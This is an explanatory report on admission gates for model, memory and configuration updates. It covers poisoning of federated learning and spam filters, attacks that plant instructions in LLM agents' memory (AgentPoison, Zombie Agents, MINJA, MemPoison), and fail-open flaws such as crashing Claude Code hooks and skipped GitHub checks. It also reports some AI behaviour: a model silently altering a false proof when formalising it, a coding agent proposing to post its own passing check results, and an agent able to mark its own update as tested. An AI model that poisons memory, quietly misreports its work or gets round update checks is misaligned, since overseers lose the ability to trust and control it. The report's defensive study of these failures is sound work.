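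Attackers can also use the check that rejects old versions to block new ones. In what The Update Framework calls a "fast-forward attack", the attacker raises the recorded version number far above its true value. If a computer is running version 12 but has recorded version 9,000, it treats the genuine version 13 as older and refuses it. Mondoo's *CVE-2025-2888* describes a flaw in tough, a program that implements the framework, that could also block a genuine update. After a rollback, tough stored a timestamp incorrectly and refused the next update until someone cleared its stored files.

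The mail provider could give each filter an expiry date. If the gate had accepted no replacement by then, an engineer would find out why and test the old filter on recent mail. The gate should not automatically accept whatever candidate is waiting when the old filter expires. Otherwise, an attacker could make good candidates fail until that date, then submit a bad one.

### Honest contributions that look like attacks

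Filters that discard unusual contributions can also exclude honest participants. Malkani tested eight ways of combining contributions on medical data from real hospitals. Several robust rules, including the median, gave less influence to whichever hospital's contributions differed most from the rest. In the heart-disease data, this was the Swiss hospital, which held 6% of the training records. In the breast-cancer and skin-image data, the same rules tended to discount larger centres. The study is a single-author preprint, but it includes more than 54,000 training runs.

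Its figures also show how much accuracy can fall when a centre is excluded. Malkani simulated an attacker taking over a centre that held 53.4% of the skin images, and separated the harm done by the false contributions from the loss of the centre's honest data. With robust rules that count every hospital equally, the missing data lowered accuracy by 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points, and the false contributions lowered it by only another 2.3 to 3.8. An attacker could therefore do most of the damage just by getting the centre excluded.

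Weighting hospitals by the amount of data they hold creates a different weakness. A weighted median always equals the value submitted by a participant with more than half the total weight. When the large skin-image centre attacked rules that depended on these weights, the false contributions alone reduced performance by 16.1 to 25.1 points.

Better statistics may not be enough to tell unusual data from bad data. *FedPCA* (2025) found that participants with rare data and participants with wrong labels both have higher error than others. Methods designed to resist bad data reduce the influence of both groups, while methods designed to help people with rare data increase it for both. According to Sun and colleagues, a large contribution is similarly ambiguous, since it may come from someone the model serves badly or from an attacker who has scaled it up. Their filter uses 20 trusted, labelled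 examples of each class to help separate the two cases, but it still rejected up to 9.7% of contributions from the honest participants whom the model served worst.

An attacker can exploit Krum without sending anything that looks false. Zhang and colleagues describe a "mimic attack", in which dishonest participants copy one honest contribution to give it more influence than the others. Suppose four honest phones send 0, 4, 8 and 12, and a fifth copies the 12. The two identical contributions each score 16 and the others score at least 32. Krum picks the lowest score, so it adopts 12, which was at the edge of the honest range. The server can't identify the copy by its content, because an honest phone sent the same value.

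### False alarms that get a gate switched off

Nelson and colleagues simulated attackers who wanted a spam filter to misclassify so much genuine mail that its users would turn it off. The same paper describes an earlier attack on Autograph, a system that wrote rules for blocking computer worms. The attacker first behaved suspiciously enough for Autograph to watch its traffic, then sent traffic that resembled legitimate use. Autograph then wrote rules that blocked legitimate users.

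An attack may also make a check indecisive. Nelson and colleagues tried a second defence that adjusted the filter's thresholds to suit the latest mail. It stopped the filter from marking genuine messages as spam, but when attack messages made up 1% of the training mail, the filter classed almost all real spam as "unsure". A fail-closed gate with a similar weakness would defer updates night after night. Its operators might then loosen the rule or start adopting updates by hand, and a bad update could get in without passing any test.

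| Attacker's aim | Default exploited | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Get a bad update accepted | Either, if the check returns a pass | Test for the specific harm, including likely triggers, and limit the number of items from each untrusted source as well as their share |
| Stop the check from answering | Fail-open | Keep everything the check needs out of outsiders' reach, and refuse updates that have no verdict |
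| Keep an old version in use | Fail-closed | Set an expiry date that alerts an engineer but does not force an adoption |
| Have honest contributions excluded | Fail-closed | Record whose contributions the filter rejects, and test some of them separately |
| Get the gate switched off | Fail-closed | Investigate any rise in refusals, and require separate approval to bypass the gate |

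## Admitting claims and memories instead of weights

The mail provider's assistant can also learn without changing its weights. It can save a fact, such as a supplier's new bank account, or a record of how it handled an earlier complaint. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in AI models, describes agents that store their past attempts and the lessons they drew from them. Some memory stores log every interaction, according to *Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering* (2025), while others let the model revise entries as needed.

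A saved entry can take effect the next time the system retrieves it. A poisoned training example has no effect until the next training run, where it is one of thousands, but a false note about a bank account can redirect a payment by itself. The store therefore needs its own gate, with a rule for admitting each entry.

### Kept unless contradicted, or kept only with support

A fail-open store keeps any entry that nothing contradicts, so it may keep a false claim because nobody has looked for evidence against it. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that a website listed the problems as open, but its owner, Thomas Bloom, meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found published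 solutions that he had missed.

A fail-closed store admits an entry only with positive support, and the support needed depends on the entry. If a user tells the assistant that she prefers short replies, her statement is enough. A change to a supplier's bank account needs confirmation from the supplier, through a phone number the company already had. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) includes skill libraries among the stores it covers. The assistant can test a skill by running it, so a saved procedure for filing invoices could be admitted after it correctly files last month's.

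In US courts, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 likewise requires the party offering expert testimony to show that it is more likely than not reliable. Without that showing, courts may not admit the testimony, according to the official note on the rule's 2023 amendment, quoted in Atlantic Legal Foundation's *Make The Most of Rule 702 Amendements* (2024).

### One claim, from arrival to retraction

A paper published on 6 May 2025 pooled the results of 51 earlier studies and claimed that using ChatGPT greatly improves students' learning. The publisher, Springer Nature, retracted it on 22 April 2026, according to CDR.cz's *ChatGPT měl zlepšovat výsledky studentů. Renomovaný časopis teď studii stáhl*. Suppose an assistant for teachers, with a store that fails closed, came across the claim in the summer of 2025.

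The store first records the journal, date and exact passage the claim came from, and how the text reached the assistant, since a paper fetched from the publisher deserves more trust than a summary pasted into a chat. The store then checks whether the passage supports the claim. It has to separate "a 2025 paper reported a large benefit" from "ChatGPT improves learning". The passage is enough to support the first claim, but the second also depends on whether the paper's analysis was sound.

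Next, the store compares the claim with anything that conflicts with it. Soon after publication, the researcher Ilkka Tuomi criticised pooling studies that may not be comparable. The store could reasonably accept the narrow claim and give the broad one the verdict "defer", which keeps it on file with its evidence but out of the assistant's answers. If the passage had reported no benefit, the store would have rejected both claims.

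When the paper is retracted, the store looks up every entry that relies on it, removes that support and applies the rule again. The narrow claim needs a correction because the paper it describes has been retracted. The broad claim has lost support, but no one has shown it to be false, so it stays on hold unless other evidence is enough. A lesson plan that the assistant based on the paper needs the same review, and the store can find the plan only if it recorded the plan's sources.

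People seldom keep such records. Jacobs, in *A major study claiming ChatGPT improves student learning has been retracted*, reports that the retracted paper has more than 500 citations and that people who cited or shared it may never see the retraction. A store that automatically removed retracted claims would have a different weakness, because an attacker could delete a true claim by forging a retraction notice. The store therefore has to check where a notice came from, as it would for any other claim.

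### When the second source copied the first

Those 500 citations could easily pass for 500 confirmations. Suppose that a false claim gets past a source's own checks 10% of the time. If two sources check it separately, it gets past both of them

$$0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$$

of the time. If the second source simply copies the first, the figure is 10%, exactly as it would be with one source, and 498 further copies leave it there. If the second source copies half the time and checks the other half, the figure is 5.5%. A rule that demands two sources is then much weaker than it looks.

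An assistant can also create the second source itself, by saving a doubtful claim, repeating it in a report, and months later reading the report as outside confirmation. Two agents that read the same web page and write separate notes can make one source look like two. Tracing each source back and counting distinct origins addresses both problems. A fail-closed store would count sources it can't trace as one, even though it will sometimes refuse a claim that has two independent sources.

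### Experiments with poisoned memories

An attacker's false memory takes effect only if the system writes it into long-term memory, retrieves it for a later request, and acts on it. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) defines these three stages separately. A check before writing can stop only the first stage, though the assistant could also check an entry's origin when retrieving it.

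*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes two attacks on agent memory. AgentPoison showed that a poisoned entry in long-term memory can take over an agent's actions. In Zombie Agents, an agent searching the web reads a malicious page and stores instructions from it, which change its behaviour when it retrieves them later. In a third attack, MINJA, the attacker only sends the agent queries, as any user might, and needs neither access to the memory store nor a malicious web page. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cites MINJA's reported results, in which more than 95% of attempts got an entry into memory and the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on most data sets. It cautions that those tests largely used idealised or controlled settings.

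A selective memory is harder to poison because the agent summarises and rewrites its input, so the attacker's wording may not survive. *MemPoison* (2026) describes an attack that avoids this by disguising its trigger as the name of a person or thing, since language models tend to copy names exactly when they rewrite a text. A set of tests published two months later, also called *MemPoison* (2026), compares ten agents with and without poisoned memories. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tests six classes of attack on two agents.

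| Experiment | Attack success | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| MINJA | Over 70% on most data sets | – |
| Six classes of attack, two agents | 50.5% on average | – |
| MemPoison, the attack | Up to 95% | Accuracy maintained |
| MemPoison, the tests, no defence | 54.7% to 66.9%, depending on the agent | 91.2% to 97.1% correct without poison |
| MemPoison, the tests, with memory sanitisation | 27.3% | 93.0% correct without poison |

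The tasks differ too much to rank the attacks by these rows, and 95% is a best case. The last two rows can be compared, and they show that sanitisation, which cleans entries of suspicious content, more than halved the attack success rate without obviously harming ordinary work. But it worked far better at the first of three difficulty levels, where 8.4% of attacks still succeeded, than at the third, where 37.0% did.

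Sanitisation is a fail-open check, and the MINJA attack exploits this. The MINJA paper reports that moderation and sanitisation tools were ineffective, and attributes this to requests that contained plausible reasoning and were harmless in context. For example, a request to use one database record in place of another may be legitimate. A fail-closed store would hold the resulting entry until somebody with the authority to redirect the lookup confirmed it.

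Records of origin would also help decide where to be strict. In the ten-agent tests, entries that arrived through a tool or from another agent corrupted answers more often than entries a user had typed. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* attributes the persistence of these attacks to agents retrieving entries without verifying their origin. It also finds that attacks succeed more often when an agent reads and writes its memory more freely.

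### What a rule for useful memories lets in

Research on which memories to admit has mostly aimed at keeping the store small and useful. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents*, present a gate called A-MAC that gives every candidate memory five marks between 0 and 1:

- utility, a language model's estimate of how useful the memory will be;
- confidence, the overlap between the memory's wording and the conversation it came from;
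- novelty, its difference from existing entries;
- recency, which halves about every 69 hours;
- type, which favours lasting facts such as preferences over passing moods.

A-MAC admits the memory if its score, a weighted average, reaches a threshold of 0.55. The weights and threshold were chosen to match labelled examples of memories worth keeping. The next table restates A-MAC's results as the two kinds of error, with some older methods for comparison.

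| Method | Good entries refused | Admitted entries that were not worth keeping |
|---|---|---|
| A-mem | 0% | 62.9% |
| A-MAC | 2.8% | 58.3% |
| MemoryBank | 41.7% | 63.2% |
| MemGPT | 66.7% | 68.4% |
| Random choice | 72.2% | 72.2% |

According to the labels, A-MAC rejected very few good entries, but more than half of what it admitted was clutter. The comparison measures agreement with the labels, not how well an agent later answers questions, so it is unclear how much the clutter harms those answers.

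*When Agents Remember Too Much* notes that A-MAC considers only usefulness and does not address poisoning. The formula bears this out. Suppose all five weights were equal and a fraudulent email announced a supplier's new bank account. The note is useful, new, recent and of a lasting type, so it could get full marks on four counts. Even with zero for confidence, its score would be

$$\frac{1 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 1}{5} = 0.8,$$

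well above the threshold. In practice the confidence mark would probably be high as well, because the assistant copied the number from the email and the wording matches. That mark can catch a detail the model invented but not a lie that somebody told it.

If the old account number is already in the store, A-MAC keeps whichever version scores higher and merges the two, and the fraudulent one has the advantage of being recent. A rule meant to keep out falsehoods would need a separate minimum for support, so that a claim couldn't make up for missing support by being useful. Training on labels like these gives little reason to add that minimum. When Zhang and colleagues removed the confidence mark, their overall measure of accuracy fell only from 0.583 to 0.568, while removing the type mark lowered it to 0.476.

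### Mathematics that a machine has checked

Proof checkers apply the strictest admissibility rule for claims. In the programming language Lean, a person or an AI model can write a theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if a step doesn't follow. A writer can still leave a gap by typing "sorry" or assume an extra axiom, so a strict library has to forbid both. The developers of one library on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, recheck every contribution with the kernel and claim that even an adversarial agent "cannot poison the library".

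OpenAI did not apply such a rule to the whole collection it released on 6 October 2026. The collection contained 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave the 42% figure on 29 November. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledges that results without a Lean proof may contain errors.

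A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. OpenAI says it found the error in an internal audit, while Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, reports that outside experts found it. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. The 17 manuscripts withdrawn or revised in that one day make up 2.4% of the collection. This is a minimum for the share with faults, because the checking had barely begun.

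A store that recorded dependencies would have found the two derived papers as soon as the first one failed. Admitting only what Lean had checked would have excluded more than half of the main results, most of which may well be true. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, with some serious errors. Storing the unchecked results separately keeps the correct ones without treating the wrong ones as verified, provided that the warning stays attached when somebody cites a result or an agent saves it. Alex Townsend of Cornell University told Retraction Watch, the source for Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

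OpenAI handled a later claim differently. On 26 October it announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework underlying much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company is keeping the 1,147-page proof private until a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, and the committee wants to be convinced before it releases anything. Because OpenAI published the claim without the proof, a fail-closed store elsewhere would have nothing to check and would have to defer accepting the claim.

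### A correct proof of something else

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement matches what the mathematician meant. Suppose a careless translation requires a number to be both greater than 10 and less than 5. No such number exists, so Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion about it.

The proof can also change in translation. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that

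$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$$

is never negative when $x$ is at least −1. The false proof factorised $p(x)$ as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. At $x = 0$ that gives −1, but $p(0)$ is 1. Asked to write this argument in Lean, the model silently used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted the result. Anyone who took Lean's approval as approval of the original argument would have been wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the proof that OpenAI announced in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. At one point, controlling a function's first $m$ derivatives requires $m + 4$ derivatives of another function in the written paper but $m + 5$ in the Lean code, so the Lean result is weaker. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound by a different argument. The researchers don't claim the written proof is wrong, and Hansen thinks the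 Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

A store could deal with this by treating the theorem and the paper as separate claims. A successful check in Lean supports the theorem, once a mathematician has confirmed that its formal statement is the intended one. The paper's intermediate results stay on hold until somebody checks them or matches each one to the code. Bastounis and colleagues argue that no program could do this matching in general, because resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Like the impossibility theorem for update gates, the result does not show how often ordinary translations go wrong.

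Proof checking also does not verify where ideas came from. In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with a Lean proof for every result. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Even if the proofs were valid, a store that kept only the proofs would have recorded the wrong origin.

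Some libraries therefore add a second check. Reviewers for TauCeti, a project on Reservoir, use AI models instructed to look for mistranslated and empty statements. Lean's main library, mathlib, relies on demanding human review. Lean Pool, also on Reservoir, replaces human review with automatic checks and evaluation by a language model to grow faster. It has reached about 900,000 lines. Its proofs contain no "sorry", but checking that a statement means what its author intended may depend on the language model.

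## How a fail-closed check comes to accept by mistake

An update gate can approve a candidate that nobody tested, even if no attacker blocks the check, much as a proof checker can approve a correct proof of the wrong statement. A team sets the rule "keep the incumbent unless the test passes", and then a program, a setting or a hurried engineer's action leads to a recorded pass that no test produced.

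### Errors and timeouts that count as a pass

Suppose the mail provider's gate calls this function and adopts the candidate only if the answer is `True`:

```
def passes(candidate):
    try:
        return score(candidate) >= required_score
    except Exception:
        return True
```

The gate is fail-closed, but the function returns a pass to it whenever the test crashes. An engineer may have written the last line so that an unreliable test server wouldn't delay the morning's filter. MITRE's public list of software weaknesses includes this one as *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*. GCVE's vulnerability database has a fuller copy of the entry under the same title, which says the weakness usually comes from wanting to "fail functional" and save on administration and support. In August 2026, GCVE listed 129 vulnerabilities of this type. One was in OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents,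 which could fail open when a chat message arrived without its channel type. That notice duplicated another, so the count overstates the number of separate flaws.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users attach scripts called hooks, which can inspect a command before the agent runs it. When a script stops, it returns a number called an exit code. In Anthropic's documentation, 0 means success and 2 means a blocking error. Blake Crosley's *Claude Code Hooks Explained* warns that any other code, including 1, lets the command go ahead. A Python script normally exits with 1 when it crashes, so a hook written to stop dangerous commands can let them through if it crashes. Newer versions let the user choose to block the command instead.

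A hook that finishes normally without giving a decision is safer than one that crashes. According to Anthropic, such a hook has not approved the command, which still has to go through the ordinary permission step. Hooks control an agent's actions, but a user could also write one to guard the file that holds the agent's standing instructions. If that hook crashed, a harness update would get through.

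Some hooks call a web service. For these hooks, Armadillo, a third-party guide to the feature, lists failed connections and timeouts as non-blocking. Treating a timeout as a pass is especially risky when the candidate can cause the timeout. For example, an endless loop in a new spam filter makes the filter useless, but it also makes the test time out, so the gate accepts the filter.

### Jobs that never ran

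Developers who share code on GitHub propose each change in a pull request, and can name checks that must pass before anyone merges it. A team that keeps an agent's prompts and tools there can use these checks as its update gate. GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* explains what happens when a required check doesn't run:

| Cause | Result |
|---|---|
| A filter or commit message skips the whole workflow | The check stays "Pending" and blocks the merge |
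| A condition skips one job in the workflow | The job reports "Success" |
| A job depends on another job that failed | GitHub skips the job, which may not block the merge |

The last case can turn a failure into an acceptance. Suppose the mail provider has one job that loads the hand-sorted messages and a second that tests the candidate on them, and requires only the second to pass. If loading fails, GitHub skips the test, and the candidate may go through because the messages were missing. To prevent this, GitHub has a setting that runs the second job regardless of the first job's result. The second job then has to check for the messages itself and report a failure if they are missing.

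CircleCI, a company whose service runs such tests, had planned to report skipped jobs as "success" but decided to report nothing, so that required checks would have to run and pass. It explains the decision in a 2025 notice, *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration*. GitHub is stricter about timeouts than about skipped jobs. Its *Status checks* lists a timeout as a separate result, which usually means someone must review the details before the merge.

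### Empty tests and unreadable answers

A check can also run to the end without testing anything. Suppose the provider requires the candidate to deliver every payroll message in the test set:

```
payroll = [m for m in messages if m.sender == payroll_office]
if all(delivers(candidate, m) for m in payroll):
    adopt(candidate)
```

If the payroll office changes its address, the first line finds no messages. In logic, a statement about every member of an empty set is true, so any candidate meets the condition, including one that sends all payroll mail to junk. The check will pass every night until someone notices.

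Averages have a similar problem. Numerical software often returns "not a number" as the average of an empty list, and any comparison of size with that value is false. A gate that refuses an update when the score is below 95% and otherwise adopts it will therefore adopt the update when there are no scores to average. The fail-closed wording, "adopt when the score is at least 95%", would keep the incumbent. In both examples, the provider can first check that the test contained the expected number of messages of each kind.

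Some gates ask a language model to judge the candidate, and a program then has to read the reply:

```
answer = judge(candidate)
if "reject" in answer:
    keep(incumbent)
else:
    adopt(candidate)
```

An empty reply, a reply that breaks off halfway and "I can't assess this file" all lead to adoption. Looking for "approve" instead doesn't solve the problem, because "I cannot approve this" contains the word. A safer program acts only on a reply that exactly matches one of two words and defers on anything else.

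Unreadable replies can matter more than bad judgement. Suppose the judge recognises 99% of bad candidates when its reply is readable, but 3% of its replies are not. The share of bad candidates that get through is

$$0.97 \times 0.01 + 0.03 \approx 4\%,$$

and three-quarters of those get through because of the program that reads the reply. A better judge would hardly change the result.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

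The security company CrowdStrike ran a check on its updates, and the check gave a faulty file a clear pass. On 19 July 2024, the company sent that file to Windows computers running its Falcon software, and they crashed. Microsoft estimated that this affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. ABC News reported that the failure grounded flights, took broadcasters off the air and disrupted banks, hospitals and shops.

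Falcon receives two kinds of update. New versions of the program, which include its machine-learning models, go through automated and manual tests, then to CrowdStrike's staff and early adopters before other customers. Customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. The other kind, Rapid Response Content, contains rules for recognising new attack techniques. It resembles a harness update because it changes what the program looks for without changing its code or models. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) shows that these files had a shorter release process, in which a program called the Content Validator checked each one before release.

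CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February, when a new version of Falcon introduced a type of rule with 21 fields. The code that supplied data to those rules gave them only 20 values. Testing didn't reveal the mismatch because every rule tested had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value. CrowdStrike released four rules of this type in March and April, also with wildcards in that field, and they all worked.

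One of two new rules released on 19 July specified a value to match in the 21st field. The validator compared the rule with the written definition, which allowed 21 fields, and passed it. On customers' computers, Falcon tried to read a 21st value that did not exist. It read past the end of its data and crashed Windows.

A stricter default would not have helped, because the validator's result was neither missing nor inconclusive. The validator tested whether the file matched a document, but it needed to test whether Falcon could run the file. CrowdStrike writes that it released the rules partly because of "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator" and partly because earlier rules had worked. But the four earlier releases never used the 21st field, so their success was no evidence of what would happen when a rule did.

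CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. That protected computers that came online later, but many that had already crashed kept restarting. Ten days later, the company reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online. Releasing the file to a small group first would have limited the damage, even with the same faulty validator.

The company addressed each failure separately. Its build tools now check that the number of fields matches the number of values, and Falcon checks that a value exists before reading it. Tests try every field with something other than a wildcard. The company also tests each new rule individually, then releases it to successively larger groups of computers, pausing to collect data before each step.

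### How wrongful refusals lead to bypasses

A gate that often refuses good updates gives people a reason to bypass it. On GitHub, for example, if a workflow runs only when certain files change, a pull request that changes other files waits for a result that will never arrive.

An older version of GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* recommended adding a second job that has the same name as the required one, runs when the real test doesn't, and always passes. This unblocks harmless changes, but it depends on keeping two lists of files up to date. If a developer creates a new folder of code and forgets to add it to the lists, changes there will trigger only the job that always passes. GitHub now advises against requiring workflows that can be skipped.

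In *Allow required checks to pass/skip, not fail, when using path filtering*, a discussion among GitHub users, one developer describes a similar solution. The team requires only one check, a job that collects the results of all the other jobs and fails only if one of them failed. This job is fail-open for skipped tests. That is reasonable when a change cannot affect the code a test covers, but the job also accepts skips caused by a badly written condition.

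In *Support “Skipped” Status in GitHub Checks for Harness CI Stages*, the user Frequent Jay asks the testing service Harness to report untriggered tests as "skipped", which GitHub counts as success. Otherwise, pull requests stay blocked indefinitely.

AI agents can propose such workarounds too. In June 2026, GitHub's coding agent, Copilot (2026), proposed in *Satisfy required status checks for docs-only PRs via GitHub Actions status posting* that a project post the missing results itself so that changes to its documentation could go through. The project closed the proposal without merging it.

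These cases show why people want to loosen a gate, but none of them records how often a harmful change got through as a result. Some arithmetic shows how the habit can form. Suppose the mail provider tests 1,000 candidates, of which 10 are bad. The gate refuses all 10, but also 20% of the good ones:

| | Bad candidates refused | Good candidates refused | Refusals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
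| Gate refuses 20% of good candidates | 10 | 198 | 4.8% |
| Gate refuses 1% of good candidates | 10 | about 10 | about 50% |

An engineer who overrides every refusal from the first gate will be right 95 times in 100. She will be inclined to think refusals can be ignored, although overriding them all lets in every bad candidate. This is alert fatigue, in which people stop taking warnings seriously because most are false. Fixing the causes of wrongful refusals can therefore improve safety even if the gate catches no more bad candidates.

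### Emergency overrides

An emergency sometimes justifies adopting an update before its tests finish, for example when spammers find a way past the filter. But the override that allows this also saves time when there is no emergency. Once engineers use it for every deadline, the provider has a second, unchecked way to release updates.

Restricting overrides to a few people can also slow repairs, as Cloudflare found after its outages in 2025. Only a handful of its staff had emergency access, and only to a few tools. The company has since set up backup authorisation for 18 important services, and more than 200 people practised using it in April 2026. Wider access speeds up repairs, but it also makes it easier to use overrides routinely.

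The mail provider could narrow what its emergency path allows. The provider can restore the last accepted filter without an override if that filter's pass is still valid, so many emergencies wouldn't need one. For the rest, each override could cover a single candidate, require a second person's approval and expire after a day. The usual tests would still run, and the provider would restore the old filter if the new one failed them or had no result when the override expired. A monthly count would show whether overrides had become routine.

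### One path, with checks the proposer cannot change

The CrowdStrike and Cloudflare outages each came through the faster of two release routes. Cloudflare has since built Snapstone, a common system for releasing configuration changes gradually. Previously, each team had to arrange gradual release itself, and coverage was uneven. When Cloudflare's engineers discover a new type of risky change, they can now add it to Snapstone.

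A single path to acceptance also needs protection from whoever proposes the update. According to GitHub, anyone with permission to write to a repository can set the result of any status check in it. An agent with that permission could mark its own update as tested. The owner can prevent this by requiring the result to come from a specific app, as long as the agent doesn't control the app or its tests.

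In Soni's agent platform, the control layer issues a single-use token after an "allow" verdict, and the component that carries out actions refuses any action without a matching token. The mail provider could do the same for updates. The gate would sign the exact file that passed the test, and the mail server would load only signed files. A skipped test would then produce no signature, and a file that changed after the test would no longer match its signature. The gate could still sign a bad update if the test were faulty, so the provider also has to check that the test works.

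### Candidates that the gate must refuse

Soni argues that a checker that cannot fail proves nothing. He therefore gives each rule in his platform at least one deliberately broken model that the checker must reject. The checker found the violation in 4 steps in a model where an action can reach the outside world without a token, in 8 steps where an agent continues to act after its supervisor has stopped it, and in 5 steps where an agent uses the same token twice. The platform's permanent test suite includes these trials, so the suite fails if a later change leaves the checker unable to find faults.

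The mail provider could send broken candidates through its own gate every week, with a dummy server at the end in case one is accepted:

| What the provider submits | What an acceptance would reveal |
|---|---|
| A filter that delivers all mail | The test doesn't measure how much spam the filter catches |
| A filter that junks payroll messages | The set of payroll messages is empty |
| A filter that never finishes | A timeout counts as a pass |
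| A file that the test program can't open | An error counts as a pass |
| A good filter, with the judge's reply replaced by nonsense | An unreadable reply counts as approval |

It should also submit a known-good filter while the test is working normally. Otherwise, a gate that refuses everything would get a perfect result.

Testing with broken candidates reveals only the faults that somebody thought to plant. A file with a specific value in the 21st field would have exposed CrowdStrike's error, but only if the company had run it in Falcon itself, because the validator would have passed such a file. CrowdStrike now tests every field in turn, so it can plant faults without guessing which field matters.

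Testing a gate on a few broken candidates also reveals little about its error rate. A gate that wrongly passes one kind of bad candidate 5% of the time will probably reject the first one it checks. To rule out an error rate that high with 95% confidence, the provider would need 59 independent rejections in a row, and the result would apply only to that kind of candidate.

Soni also tried his self-improvement gate on real hardware. A small language model's accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20% to 70% after the gate accepted a strategy the system had proposed. In the same run, the gate rejected one candidate that only made the model more confident and another that made it less accurate. Soni acknowledges that the main limitation of these results is that he graded his own system. He planned a public challenge for outside attackers and a long trial with thresholds fixed in advance, but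 had completed neither when he published the paper.

### Rules that only tighten

In Soni's demonstration of automatic tightening, the platform lowered its threshold for notifying someone from a risk score of 0.80 to 0.59 after several near misses. Soni writes that the system, left unattended, "can only converge toward caution", because only a person can loosen the policy.

A one-way rule for changing the gate's own standard could almost stop learning. Some of the evidence for tightening will be noise, and a mistaken change stays in place unless a person approves reversing it. If each change makes the gate refuse 5% of the good updates it would otherwise have accepted, the share of the original good updates it still accepts after $n$ changes is $0.95^n$. That is about half after 14 changes and 8% after 50, even if each change looked negligible when the system made it.

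Soni avoids this by keeping the two kinds of rule separate. The automatic tightening applies to the policy on what the agent may do, while the standard for accepting new capabilities stays fixed. That standard still allowed the gain from 20% to 70%. In his tests on three sets of recorded cases, the adjusted thresholds reduced missed detections from between 50% and 67% to zero, with no false alarms before or after. Live data are usually harder to separate, though, and an agent that is allowed to do less has fewer experiences to learn from.

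Whether a change makes a system stricter or looser can also be unclear. A mail filter that needs less evidence to call a message spam is stricter with spammers but more likely to send an invoice to the junk folder. Soni's platform can classify its changes mechanically because they adjust thresholds and lists of blocked actions. A new set of weights may be stricter in thousands of cases and looser in thousands of others, so no mechanical rule can classify it as either.

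Whether learning continues then depends on the people who approve requests to loosen the rules. If they never look at the requests, the rules stay as tight as the system has made them. If they receive hundreds and approve them out of habit, the one-way rule gives no protection. They have a better reason to act when the gate starts refusing the known good filter that the provider submits every week, because the rules have then probably become too tight, or the test has broken.

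## Admission rules set by regulators and AI developers

The mail provider writes its own admissibility rule, runs its own tests and decides when to loosen either. The maker of a medical device can't do all of this alone, because a regulator has to authorise the device and may also have to authorise its updates. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic still make most of these decisions themselves. In each case, the rule's effect depends on what evidence is required, who judges it, and what happens if nobody provides any.

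### Approving the gate instead of each update

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if it diagnoses or treats disease. The maker generally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If a model improves with every monthly retraining, its maker might therefore have to apply every month.

Since December 2022, US law has let device makers carry out future changes without applying again if FDA has authorised them in a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes the changes and their tests in its application, and FDA authorises the plan along with the device. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the method for developing, testing and releasing them, and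 their likely impact. The 2024 edition, which it replaced, explains that the maker sets the pass marks in advance and uses test data that the model has never seen, generally from different sites than the training data. A plan can cover changes that software makes automatically as well as those that engineers make.

| Proposed change | Who decides | If the evidence is missing or falls short |
|---|---|---|
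| In the plan, and made by the planned method | The maker | The plan no longer covers the change, and the old version stays |
| In the plan, but made by another method | FDA, in most cases | The old version stays until FDA authorises the change |
| Outside the plan, and could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | FDA | The old version stays until FDA authorises the change |
| Outside the plan, and too minor to need an application | The maker, which has to document the change | The maker's own procedures apply |

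According to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*, the 2025 edition of the guidance requires a new application for a change that fails the plan's criteria. StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* describes FDA's example of a patient monitor. The maker may retrain the model within set margins, but a claim that the monitor predicts something new falls outside the plan.

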